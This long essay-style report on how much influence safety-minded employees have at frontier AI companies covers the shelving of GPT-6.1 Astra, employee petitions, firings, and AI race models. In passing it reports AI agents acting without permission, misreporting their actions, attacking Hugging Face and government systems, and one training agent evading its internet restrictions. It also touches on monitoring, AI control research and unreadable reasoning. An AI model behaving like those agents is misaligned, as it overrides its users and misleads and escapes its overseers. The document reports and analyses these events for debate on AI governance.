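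A director in Siva's position who did care about such problems could put the tests into the schedule himself. He would probably do more for his products than a fairness team that he never called.

Unlike a director, the engineer doesn't set the launch date or choose the tests, and she may never see the safety team's results. Her company judges her by how much she improves its models, so the time she spends on safety doesn't help her get promoted. But she may notice odd behaviour during training before anyone else does, and colleagues may take her concerns more seriously because she is good at the work they respect.

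A junior safety researcher can't stop a launch either. But she is paid to find problems, so raising them doesn't look like a distraction from her job, and her manager is supposed to take them to the people who decide on the launch. For someone starting a career, the safety team therefore looks like the better place to influence a release, and the work does less to speed up AI.

At senior levels the comparison is closer. The head of a large capabilities team may be able to delay a model on her own authority, while the head of a safety team can only recommend a delay. But reaching that position takes years of capabilities work. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees suggested rising into leadership to change things from the top, but said you would have to "compromise your ideals quite heavily" on the way up. An engineer who plans to do this is making AI more capable now in return for influence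 that she may never get, or may no longer want to use.

### Ten worried people at a careless company

Some precautions need much less agreement from other people than changing a company's decision does. In January 2025 Buck Shlegeris argued in *Ten people on the inside* that a handful of staff could make even a careless company considerably safer. He works at Redwood Research, which studies ways to limit the harm an AI system can do even if it is trying to cause harm.

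Shlegeris imagines a company in a hurry whose leaders occasionally talk about AI risk but don't take the danger of misaligned AI seriously. The ten employees who do take it seriously can't delay a release, and they have to be careful about annoying people. They keep their jobs because it is easier for the company to let them work than to fire them.

That limits them to precautions that use few of the company's resources and make almost no work for anyone else. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the group having 3% of the company's computing power. The company will drop anything that gets in other people's way, but the group can use methods as complicated as it likes if it deals with the complications itself. It can also do alignment research and collect evidence of danger that might change its bosses' minds.

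If this works, the benefit per person could be very large. Suppose the ten of them together lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, or 0.1 points each. On the invented figures above, each would offset the acceleration caused by about 670 average employees. If together they lower it by only a hundredth of a point, each would still offset about seven.

The discussion below *Ten people on the inside* was mostly about whether such precautions exist. One commenter, drawing partly on experience at Google, thought that almost no useful measure leaves everyone else's work untouched. Even finding out how a system works means interrupting the people who run it. In a rushed company, anyone who wants to change a working system has to show that the benefit is worth the risk of breaking it. The commenter made one exception, for after-the-fact checks of records showing how the company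 uses its own models. These would inconvenience some people, but probably not many.

They also disagreed about how much computing power the group would get. Ten people out of 1,000 researchers are 1% of the staff. Another participant, who had argued for the higher figure of 3%, thought the group could get more than its share when its requests were obviously reasonable. The sceptic guessed 0.3%, since the company would value the group's work less than anyone else's, but thought even that would allow useful safety work. So the amount of computing power matters less to the argument than whether the other employees will put up with the precautions.

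Other commenters listed ways the company could shut the group out. It might stop teams from sharing information, or decide that people who worry about misalignment are troublemakers and stop hiring them. If AI took over most of the research, a small trusted circle could continue in secret without the group. Shlegeris's critics also doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would achieve much. A defender of the argument agreed that at least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill.

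The argument supports having a few safety specialists at every company, but it does little to justify the engineer working on capabilities, because Shlegeris's ten people work on safety. It is also weaker for companies that already have many safety specialists. One participant said that it didn't apply to Anthropic for this reason, though Anthropic might still be a good place to do research that other companies could use. A safety researcher who mainly wants to get precautions adopted may therefore do the most good at a company she doesn't trust.

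### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had done badly in internal tests. This may be an example of safety staff stopping a release.

OpenAI had designed the model to carry out long tasks in ChatGPT and Codex with little supervision. Its safety team found that the model sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it was doing, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model was less likely than before to give up when a task became difficult, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's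 head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI planned to keep the model's underlying system and train it further for later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI abandoned the launch after researchers flagged the model's behaviour. The staff who tested the model clearly mattered, because the public had never used it and customers couldn't have complained. The decision also had a commercial cost. The news came out on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference, the same day Anthropic launched a new model.

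But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. That summer, hundreds of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security exercise. Later investigations found that agents had used similar methods against systems belonging to the United Nations and the Australian government. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June and was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Releasing a model that overstepped its instructions and misreported what it had done would have given OpenAI's critics new evidence.

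OpenAI had also just stopped training and evaluating its most powerful models, and running them with access to tools, until it had taken further precautions. It did so because of an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got round the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the run ended about two and a half hours later. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

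The September pause seems to have resulted more from the incident than from anyone's persuasion. Staff still deserve some of the credit, because one of them had set up the monitoring. Without it, OpenAI might have found out about the incident much later, or from someone outside the company.

Credit for the shelved release is harder to divide. If nobody had tested whether the model stayed within its instructions, OpenAI would probably have launched it. If the tests had found the same problems in a year with less outside pressure, the executives might have launched it anyway with a warning to users. Most likely, both the tests and the pressure were necessary, since a bad test result is easier to ignore when no court or senator is asking about the company's models. Ali and colleagues' interviewees similarly agreed that regulation would push company leaders to take their work seriously, especially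 if breaking the rules carried a fine.

Even if the safety team changed OpenAI's decision, any one member of it may not have. Another head of safety systems might have made the same recommendation from the same results. Much of the influence may belong to whoever decided, perhaps long before, to test for this behaviour and set the standard a model had to meet. News reports don't reveal who that was, or whether any executive argued for going ahead.

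They also don't mention a worried capabilities engineer changing anyone's mind. There may have been one, since companies rarely publish their internal arguments. But the visible influence in this case came from people whose job was to test the model and report what they found, and the engineer's offer is for a different job.

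## How employees acting together gain and lose bargaining power

A company that can replace one stubborn engineer within a month can't replace a hundred that quickly. Since 2018, staff at technology companies have relied on this to try to change what their employers build and who they sell it to. The engineer's second claim, that she can change decisions, is stronger if she counts on her colleagues as well as herself.

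### Voice and exit

The usual way of thinking about such conflicts comes from the 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, in which the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they deal with gets worse. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication.

Being able to leave can make people's complaints more effective or less. Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, and in a passage that Cato Unbound quotes, Hirschman wrote that voice, his term for complaining, is "appreciably strengthened" by the threat of exit. But people who leave stop complaining. One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, which kept giving poor service while they lost business to lorries. The railways were state-owned and could survive without the money, and the customers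 who switched were those who cared most about reliability and would have complained loudest.

Loyal employees complain for longer before they leave, but threatening to leave doesn't work if they obviously never will. Employees therefore have the most bargaining power while they are still at the company but are able to leave and might do so.

Managers can also use exit to their advantage. When prominent dissenters leave, the employees who stay lose their leaders. Brito Vieira, writing about silence in Hirschman's model, describes such departures as a safety valve that relieves pressure inside an organisation.

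In later reflections on his book, Hirschman recalled assuming that leaving usually involves no sacrifice, while complaining takes time and effort. At a frontier AI company, the reverse is often true. Criticising the company online takes a minute, but resigning can mean giving up a lot of shares. That makes a threat to resign less believable, although the threat is very persuasive if the company believes it. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for the very best researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, giving those researchers great leverage over their employers.

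A capabilities researcher who wants AI to slow down hurts her employer most by moving to a rival, but then she speeds up the rival instead.

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. In spring 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

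The protesters got a good part of what they wanted, but Google still finished the contract, kept doing other work for the military, and made a narrower pledge on weapons than they had asked for. The initial contract was small by Google's standards. The protest was also widely reported, so executives may have worried about the company's reputation as much as about losing staff.

Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and another senior executive defended the new principles by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

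The protest did not end Project Maven either. By 2026 the programme was using a model made by Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*. Google's staff had changed which company did the work, but that matters much less to people worried about the result than to those who don't want to do the work themselves.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

The strongest show of staff power at an AI company was directed against the board responsible for restraining that company. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter telling the board to resign and reinstate him. They warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which they said had promised them all jobs. Altman was back within a week,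 and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The employees' threat to leave is a strong example of the kind of credible threat Hirschman described, because nearly all of them had signed and they all had somewhere to go. If they had left, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff.

Microsoft and other investors also pressed the board to bring Altman back, and employees had a financial interest in the outcome because OpenAI had been arranging a sale that would let them cash in some of their shares. Employees also complained that the board never properly explained its decision. So the letter doesn't prove that they cared little about safety. But the board existed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits, and after this episode any future board would know that the staff could overrule it.

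Bargaining power lets employees get what most of them want, which may not be what the engineer wants. If the company needs her skills, her signature strengthens any letter she signs, but her refusal to sign a popular letter won't make much difference.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over how the military could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic would not allow their use in autonomous kill chains, where AI finds and strikes targets without a human deciding, because it thought the technology wasn't reliable enough yet. It also objected to mass surveillance of Americans. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, that asked their own bosses to refuse the same demands. They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that another would give in.

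The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and eventually signed one with OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety says OpenAI's contract allows autonomous kill chains, while OpenAI says it doesn't let its models direct autonomous weapons. Either way, the letter did not stop a rival from taking Anthropic's place.

Anthropic's refusal is also weak evidence of employees' power, because its leaders held the same position as its staff. Employees seem to have had more influence afterwards, when the company was trying to repair relations. Curi reports that researchers complicated its efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, but doesn't explain how.

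### A petition and a resignation

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing that research.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an early count of the letter's signatures. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The employee totals came from LinkedIn and presumably included many people outside research. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among them.

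OpenAI and Anthropic quickly endorsed the petition, but it required nothing difficult of them. Their staff had asked the government for the ability to slow down later. Mowshowitz thinks this careful wording let people sign even if they disagreed about how dangerous AI is or whether it was time to act. It also let companies agree without changing their plans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the petition himself, so employees who signed were not defying him.

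Executives had their own reasons to support the petition. Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that it echoed recent calls by Altman and Hassabis for an international watchdog, and that Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI. OpenAI had also disclosed the attack on Hugging Face the week before.

The petition probably did more by showing worried employees how many others agreed with them. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing. Someone who thinks she is the only worried person on her team will probably keep quiet.

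Jacob Coxon's resignation in September had a much bigger effect than the loss of one employee could explain. He wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". Nolan reports that Hubinger backed him and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

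Employees had already been saying such things to each other. "Jacob took the group chat public," one wrote to colleagues, according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind then spoke out under their own names, and some employees urged top executives to pause development. The same week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress.

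Hirschman's original theory would have predicted less criticism inside Anthropic after Coxon, one of its critics, left. But his 1993 essay *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* describes an exception in East Germany, where mass emigration and mass demonstrations together brought down the communist regime in 1989. Coxon's departure worked in a similar way because it was public and many of his colleagues already agreed with him. Their support was harder to dismiss than his criticism, since they still worked there and had more to lose.

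It is less clear how much the outcry changed. The companies were already under pressure over the Hugging Face attack, and Coxon called an outside report on it "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". Altman's offer also depended on what rivals did. The most concrete result was a promise by both chief executives to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In October Anthropic announced such an agreement with METR, the nonprofit AI tester that had written the report on the attack. Coxon can take some credit for the timing, but the attack had shown the need for outside checks before he resigned.

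### From petitions to organised labour

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is trying to turn these bursts of protest into something more lasting. Its stated aims include helping workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in the week Coxon resigned. She encouraged people staying in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage.

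Astral Codex Ten, which supports the coalition, argues that AI researchers could organise without forming an official union. US labour law protects "concerted activity", which can be as few as two employees acting together over their working conditions. A company can't legally fire them for organising, or for striking over those conditions. If they strike over something else, such as the design of a new model, they lose that protection. The blog argues that losing it hardly matters, because good researchers are so hard to replace that a company wouldn't dare fire dozens of them.

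The blog suggests an agreement between staff at different companies. Suppose OpenAI wants to build a looped transformer, a design that repeatedly passes information through the same parts of a model and could let it reason more without writing its reasoning down. That would make the model harder to monitor. Suppose also that OpenAI's leaders say they have to build it because Anthropic will. OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff to promise to strike if Anthropic builds one, and promise in return to strike if OpenAI does. Neither company would then need to build one for fear that the other will.

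Executives who want such a deal might welcome this, because companies that agree among themselves to slow down could break antitrust law. The blog acknowledges that the staff agreement might also be on the edge of legality, and that Meta or a Chinese company could still build the model. It doesn't mention that US labour law generally excludes supervisors and managers from these protections, and some of the researchers with the most leverage run teams.

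No AI company has yet faced such a strike, but it would fix two weaknesses of the earlier protests. *Pacing the Frontier* involved no threat, and the letter about the Pentagon didn't bind OpenAI to refuse what Anthropic had refused.

### How far researchers moved OpenAI

By October 2026, researchers had told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation, and political candidates who supported it, towards working with lawmakers in several states. The company had recently backed an Illinois bill requiring AI companies to be more open and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, had dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

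An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had plenty of internal debate, but that its policy ultimately depended on "what we're seeing in our own technology and how quickly its capabilities are advancing". But people close to the companies told Curi that executives were responding to public hostility and had decided that, if some regulation was inevitable, they should help write it.

The researchers and the company each have an interest in their own version of events. Brockman's decision to stop paying for political campaigns is the researchers' best evidence, because faster progress in AI doesn't explain it, though public hostility might. The company's support for the bills is harder to credit to staff, since a company that expects regulation has good commercial reasons to support a version it can accept.

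One OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. Wiblin also thinks pressure works partly because companies fear that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. If so, people outside the companies have some of this power too, because a sought-after researcher who turns down a job and says publicly why adds to the same fear without having sped up AI.

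### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October, OpenAI said it had fired three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had been trying to get companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular.

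They had also criticised OpenAI in public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes Korbak's post of 11 September, in which he said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. He lost his job within three weeks of the post.

The researchers say the company gave each of them a different reason. Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang said she was told it was because she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had been given this access for recruiting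 and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. They say that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.

OpenAI replied that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It didn't say what the breach was.

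*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a later Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, traced the firings to a leak inquiry. On 1 September, The Information had published a story about a new technique in OpenAI's Astra that made the model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI suspected the three of passing secrets about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research who was helping METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

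All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this was not its only reason. It also said it had no problem with Wang's email access itself.

OpenAI's shifting and incomplete explanations make the researchers' complaint easier to believe. Wiblin thought the original reasons were probably pretexts. But a company can't check messages that have disappeared, and it has a legitimate interest in keeping its designs secret. OpenAI also didn't fire everyone who spoke out. By the researchers' own count, 394 of its employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the firings were retaliation, a response to a real breach of the rules or an angry reaction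 to a leak.

The effect on other staff may not depend on the actual reason for the firings. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand, from someone in a dispute with the company, but one would expect people to be afraid after seeing three colleagues fired without knowing which rule they broke. OpenAI had fired two other researchers over alleged leaks in 2024. The Information reported at the time that one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman.

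The three ended their letter by reminding the company that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Employees had posted those words widely on social media in November 2023 to get Altman back. The slogan was true when 700 people were threatening to leave together, but OpenAI could do without three.

OpenAI kept cooperating with outsiders after losing the researchers. It agreed with them that the whole industry had to keep models' reasoning readable, and later in October it said it had run a trial in which people from METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Korbak had argued inside the company for giving METR more access, so OpenAI now has one fewer employee making that case.

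### What happens when AI does the research

Employees have this power because companies need them, and the companies are trying to reduce that need. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

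These are Anthropic's own figures, and it used its own models to produce the ratings behind the second. Neither figure measures how many people the company could do without. A researcher who no longer writes code may spend the day deciding which experiments to run, so the fact that Claude writes her code doesn't mean it can replace her.

Suppose AI does 80% of a company's research, and 30% of the human researchers go on strike. If AI could also do the strikers' work, research would hardly slow. If it couldn't, but no other work depended on theirs, the company would lose 30% of the remaining 20%, or 6% of its research. But if nothing could go ahead without a human's approval, research might fall by nearly 30%, as it would without any AI.

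Automation might increase employees' bargaining power for a while, since a company loses more work when someone who directs fifty AI agents leaves. That would end once the agents could direct themselves. Astral Codex Ten says this could start as soon as 2027 and tells employees to use their leverage soon. Fear of losing their jobs might also lead colleagues who don't worry about human extinction to join a collective effort.

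Someone who joins an AI company in late 2026 to gain influence later will need time to become valuable and win colleagues' trust, and by then the company may need far fewer researchers. That possibility is also a reason for people who already have leverage to stay and use it now.

### Whether capabilities researchers have more power

Some people would say this favours the engineer's choice of job. Companies pay the most for people who can make models better, so a walkout by the pretraining team would presumably hurt a company more than one by the safety team. An executive who finds safety staff irritating might even be glad to see them go.

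The evidence only partly supports this. Coxon worked on pretraining, and his resignation got more attention than most, but that was partly because Hubinger and Marks, who lead safety teams, said he was right. Safety researchers can also embarrass a company in ways that engineers can't, because people assume safety researchers know whether its precautions work. After a scandal, a company may need them to reassure customers and regulators. The dismissals don't settle the comparison either, since OpenAI might have reacted just as badly to engineers it suspected of leaking its designs.

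Capabilities researchers probably have more power if enough of them act together, but they also have more harm to make up for. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. On the invented figures used earlier, that many average employees would need roughly a 60% chance of changing one important decision to make up for their harm. The required chance would be lower if the group included safety staff and higher if it included star engineers.

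The engineer's own case depends on how much she adds to the group's chance of success. On the same figures, a hundred people like her would have to raise that chance by 15 percentage points. That is believable for a strike that almost has enough support to shut down a project, but much less so for a petition that the chief executive has already signed.

She would also have to be willing to walk out. If she tells her managers that she will never leave because someone worse would take her place, they have no reason to give her anything.

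## How competition and commercial pressure limit what insiders can change

The engineer's third claim is that pressure on the company will not cancel her influence. Sceptics reply that insiders win arguments for precautions that require little sacrifice, but lose when a precaution would reduce the company's revenue or funding or set it back against competitors. The precautions that require such sacrifices, such as holding back a model for months, are often the ones that matter most. A safety-minded employee could therefore win many arguments and still lose the few she joined the company to win.

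Companies sometimes take expensive precautions, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A sceptic can still argue that companies take precautions less often as the expense rises, and that they are more likely to reverse the expensive ones later.

If competition can reverse the decisions insiders change, they need a higher chance of changing them to break even. On the invented figures used earlier, an average employee needs a 0.15% chance of changing an important decision and a star researcher needs 15%, assuming the changed decision lasts. If only one in five such decisions survives a competitor's next release, they need 0.75% and 75%.

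### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show why competitors cut precautions. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

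A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, they know each other's capabilities, and enmity is at its maximum of 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, its score is 0.5. The rival would have to abandon all precautions to match that score, and its AI would then be certain to cause a disaster, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, the rival would be tempted to overtake it. The leader therefore stays at 0.2 and wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

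In general, a rival that overtakes the leader succeeds with probability *s* minus the leader's lead, while letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*) to the rival. The two options are equal when the safety level *s* is the lead divided by the enmity *e*. If enmity is 0.5 instead of 1, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.4 without making it worthwhile for the rival to overtake, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

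Now suppose an employee persuades the leading team to be more cautious, and the rival does whatever suits it best. These results follow from the model's rules, with enmity at 1:

| Leader's safety | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.25 | Rival | Just under 0.05 | Just over 95% |
| 0.5 | Rival | Just under 0.3 | Just over 70% |
| 1 | Rival | Just under 0.8 | Just over 20% |

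In this case, a small concession to safety leads to the worst result, because the leader loses the race and the rival has to be reckless to win it. But if the leader becomes so cautious that it is no longer a threat, the rival can be careful too. The leader would never choose this, because at maximum enmity it gets nothing from the rival's success, but an employee who cares mostly about avoiding a disaster should want the leader to be that cautious.

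That changes if a third team is close behind, with a capability of 0.45. When the leader drops out, the second team is ahead by only 0.05, so the highest safety level it can choose without falling behind is 0.05, and the chance of disaster is 95%. Companies therefore have a reasonable argument for refusing to slow down alone if several rivals are close together.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. With *µ* and enmity both at 1, and every team knowing every other team's capability, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If no team knows even its own, the risk falls to 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Knowing more makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions.

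### What the model leaves out

The model is too simple for these percentages to be taken literally. In it, the teams race only once, no regulator sets a minimum level of safety, no customer refuses an unsafe product, and every precaution slows a team down. The teams also can't make binding agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements, mergers and building trust as ways to reduce the danger.

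Later models add risks that fall on the careless developer itself. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer that ignores safety may be found out, and then nobody adopts its product. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that cuts corners suffers the resulting setback. A company facing either risk has a selfish reason to be careful, and an employee can appeal to it. That appeal works much better for preventing a data leak than for preventing human extinction, because the careless company would bear only part of the harm from extinction.

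*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a calculation of how large that selfish reason has to be. Each of two developers either always follows the safety rules or always ignores them, and one that ignores them may lose everything. With the payoffs in that study, if the chance of losing everything is below about 52%, the only stable outcome is that both ignore the rules. Above about 92%, the only stable outcome is that both follow them. In between, either outcome is stable, so each developer will follow the rules if it expects the other to. In that range, an insider who convinces her company that its rival will follow the rules could do a lot of good. This is close to the view of one expert surveyed in 2022, who put trust between companies above everything else.

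*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Both are more likely to go slowly if safety research advances quickly, outpacing it is very dangerous, and they care a lot about the future. Even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews models of this kind, notes a finding that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain. Companies that have agreed to slow down need to see each other's progress to know that nobody is cheating. The 2013 result differs because it concerns a single race, in which seeing a rival close behind tempts a company to cut precautions.

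*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what people can, is in a developer's interest. The usual argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. The paper argues that racing also increases the risks to the racer and makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, some executives who feel forced to race are mistaken about their own interests, and an insider could try to tell them so, though she would have to do it while the company was raising money.

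### Money, rivals and the law

Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe their finances and risks, so Anthropic's share offering provided figures on these pressures. The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering raised more than $107 billion, including private sales of shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

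Much of the pressure comes from computing costs. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic has promised to pay at least $417 billion for rented chips and servers since late 2025. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 rate, and Anthropic owes the money however well the business does. Its deals with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

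More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If it delayed a new model by six months, customers could switch to OpenAI or Google, since none of the three has stayed ahead for long. Customers could also keep using the old model, so the delay wouldn't cost Anthropic 80% of its revenue. The companies are competing on price too. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic took 20% off its Opus models in September.

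Still, Anthropic could afford a pause. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (an S-1 is the document a company files before listing) reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It also cites a Wall Street Journal figure of roughly $450 billion in cloud payments over seven to ten years. If Anthropic spread those payments evenly, its savings and the money from the offering would cover at least three years of them with no revenue. A few months' delay would hurt its competitive position much more than its ability to pay its bills.

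Anthropic seems most worried about its competitive position. It warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic also claims it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted to be able to slow down this research.

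If Anthropic's leaders give up a precaution, they can't blame shareholders. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. But a company that expects to need more money has to care what investors think, even if they can't outvote the founders. Before Anthropic listed, OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments from investors, according to Reuters sources cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that some analysts had suggested investors might not want two such large offerings at once. An employee who proposes a delay during such a contest is asking the company to risk more than she would be a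 year later.

Investors want some kinds of safety. Anthropic warned them that a serious incident involving any company's AI could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An insider can use that warning to argue for precautions against accidents that would make the news, but it helps her less in arguing for precautions against extinction. Mowshowitz jokes that Anthropic's stock and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone, so nobody can make money by correctly predicting it.

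Executives also point to China. The Chinese company Moonshot sells a model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models are about four months behind the best closed ones. In the race model, the leader can use its lead to work on safety. But if one American company spends four months on extra tests, it loses to another American company long before it loses to Moonshot, so the leading American companies would have to slow down together.

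Antitrust law makes it awkward for AI companies to agree to pause together. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. A pause agreed purely for safety might be legal, but a company's lawyers may not want to test that. Managers can then tell an insider that the company can't slow down because of its rivals, and that the law stops it from discussing a slowdown with them. They may sincerely believe this, but it is also a convenient excuse. Governments could solve the problem by permitting or ordering a joint slowdown. So far, the leading American companies have signed a White House document that Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* describes as a promise to "self-police". Such a promise does little to reassure a company about how fast its competitors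 are moving.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

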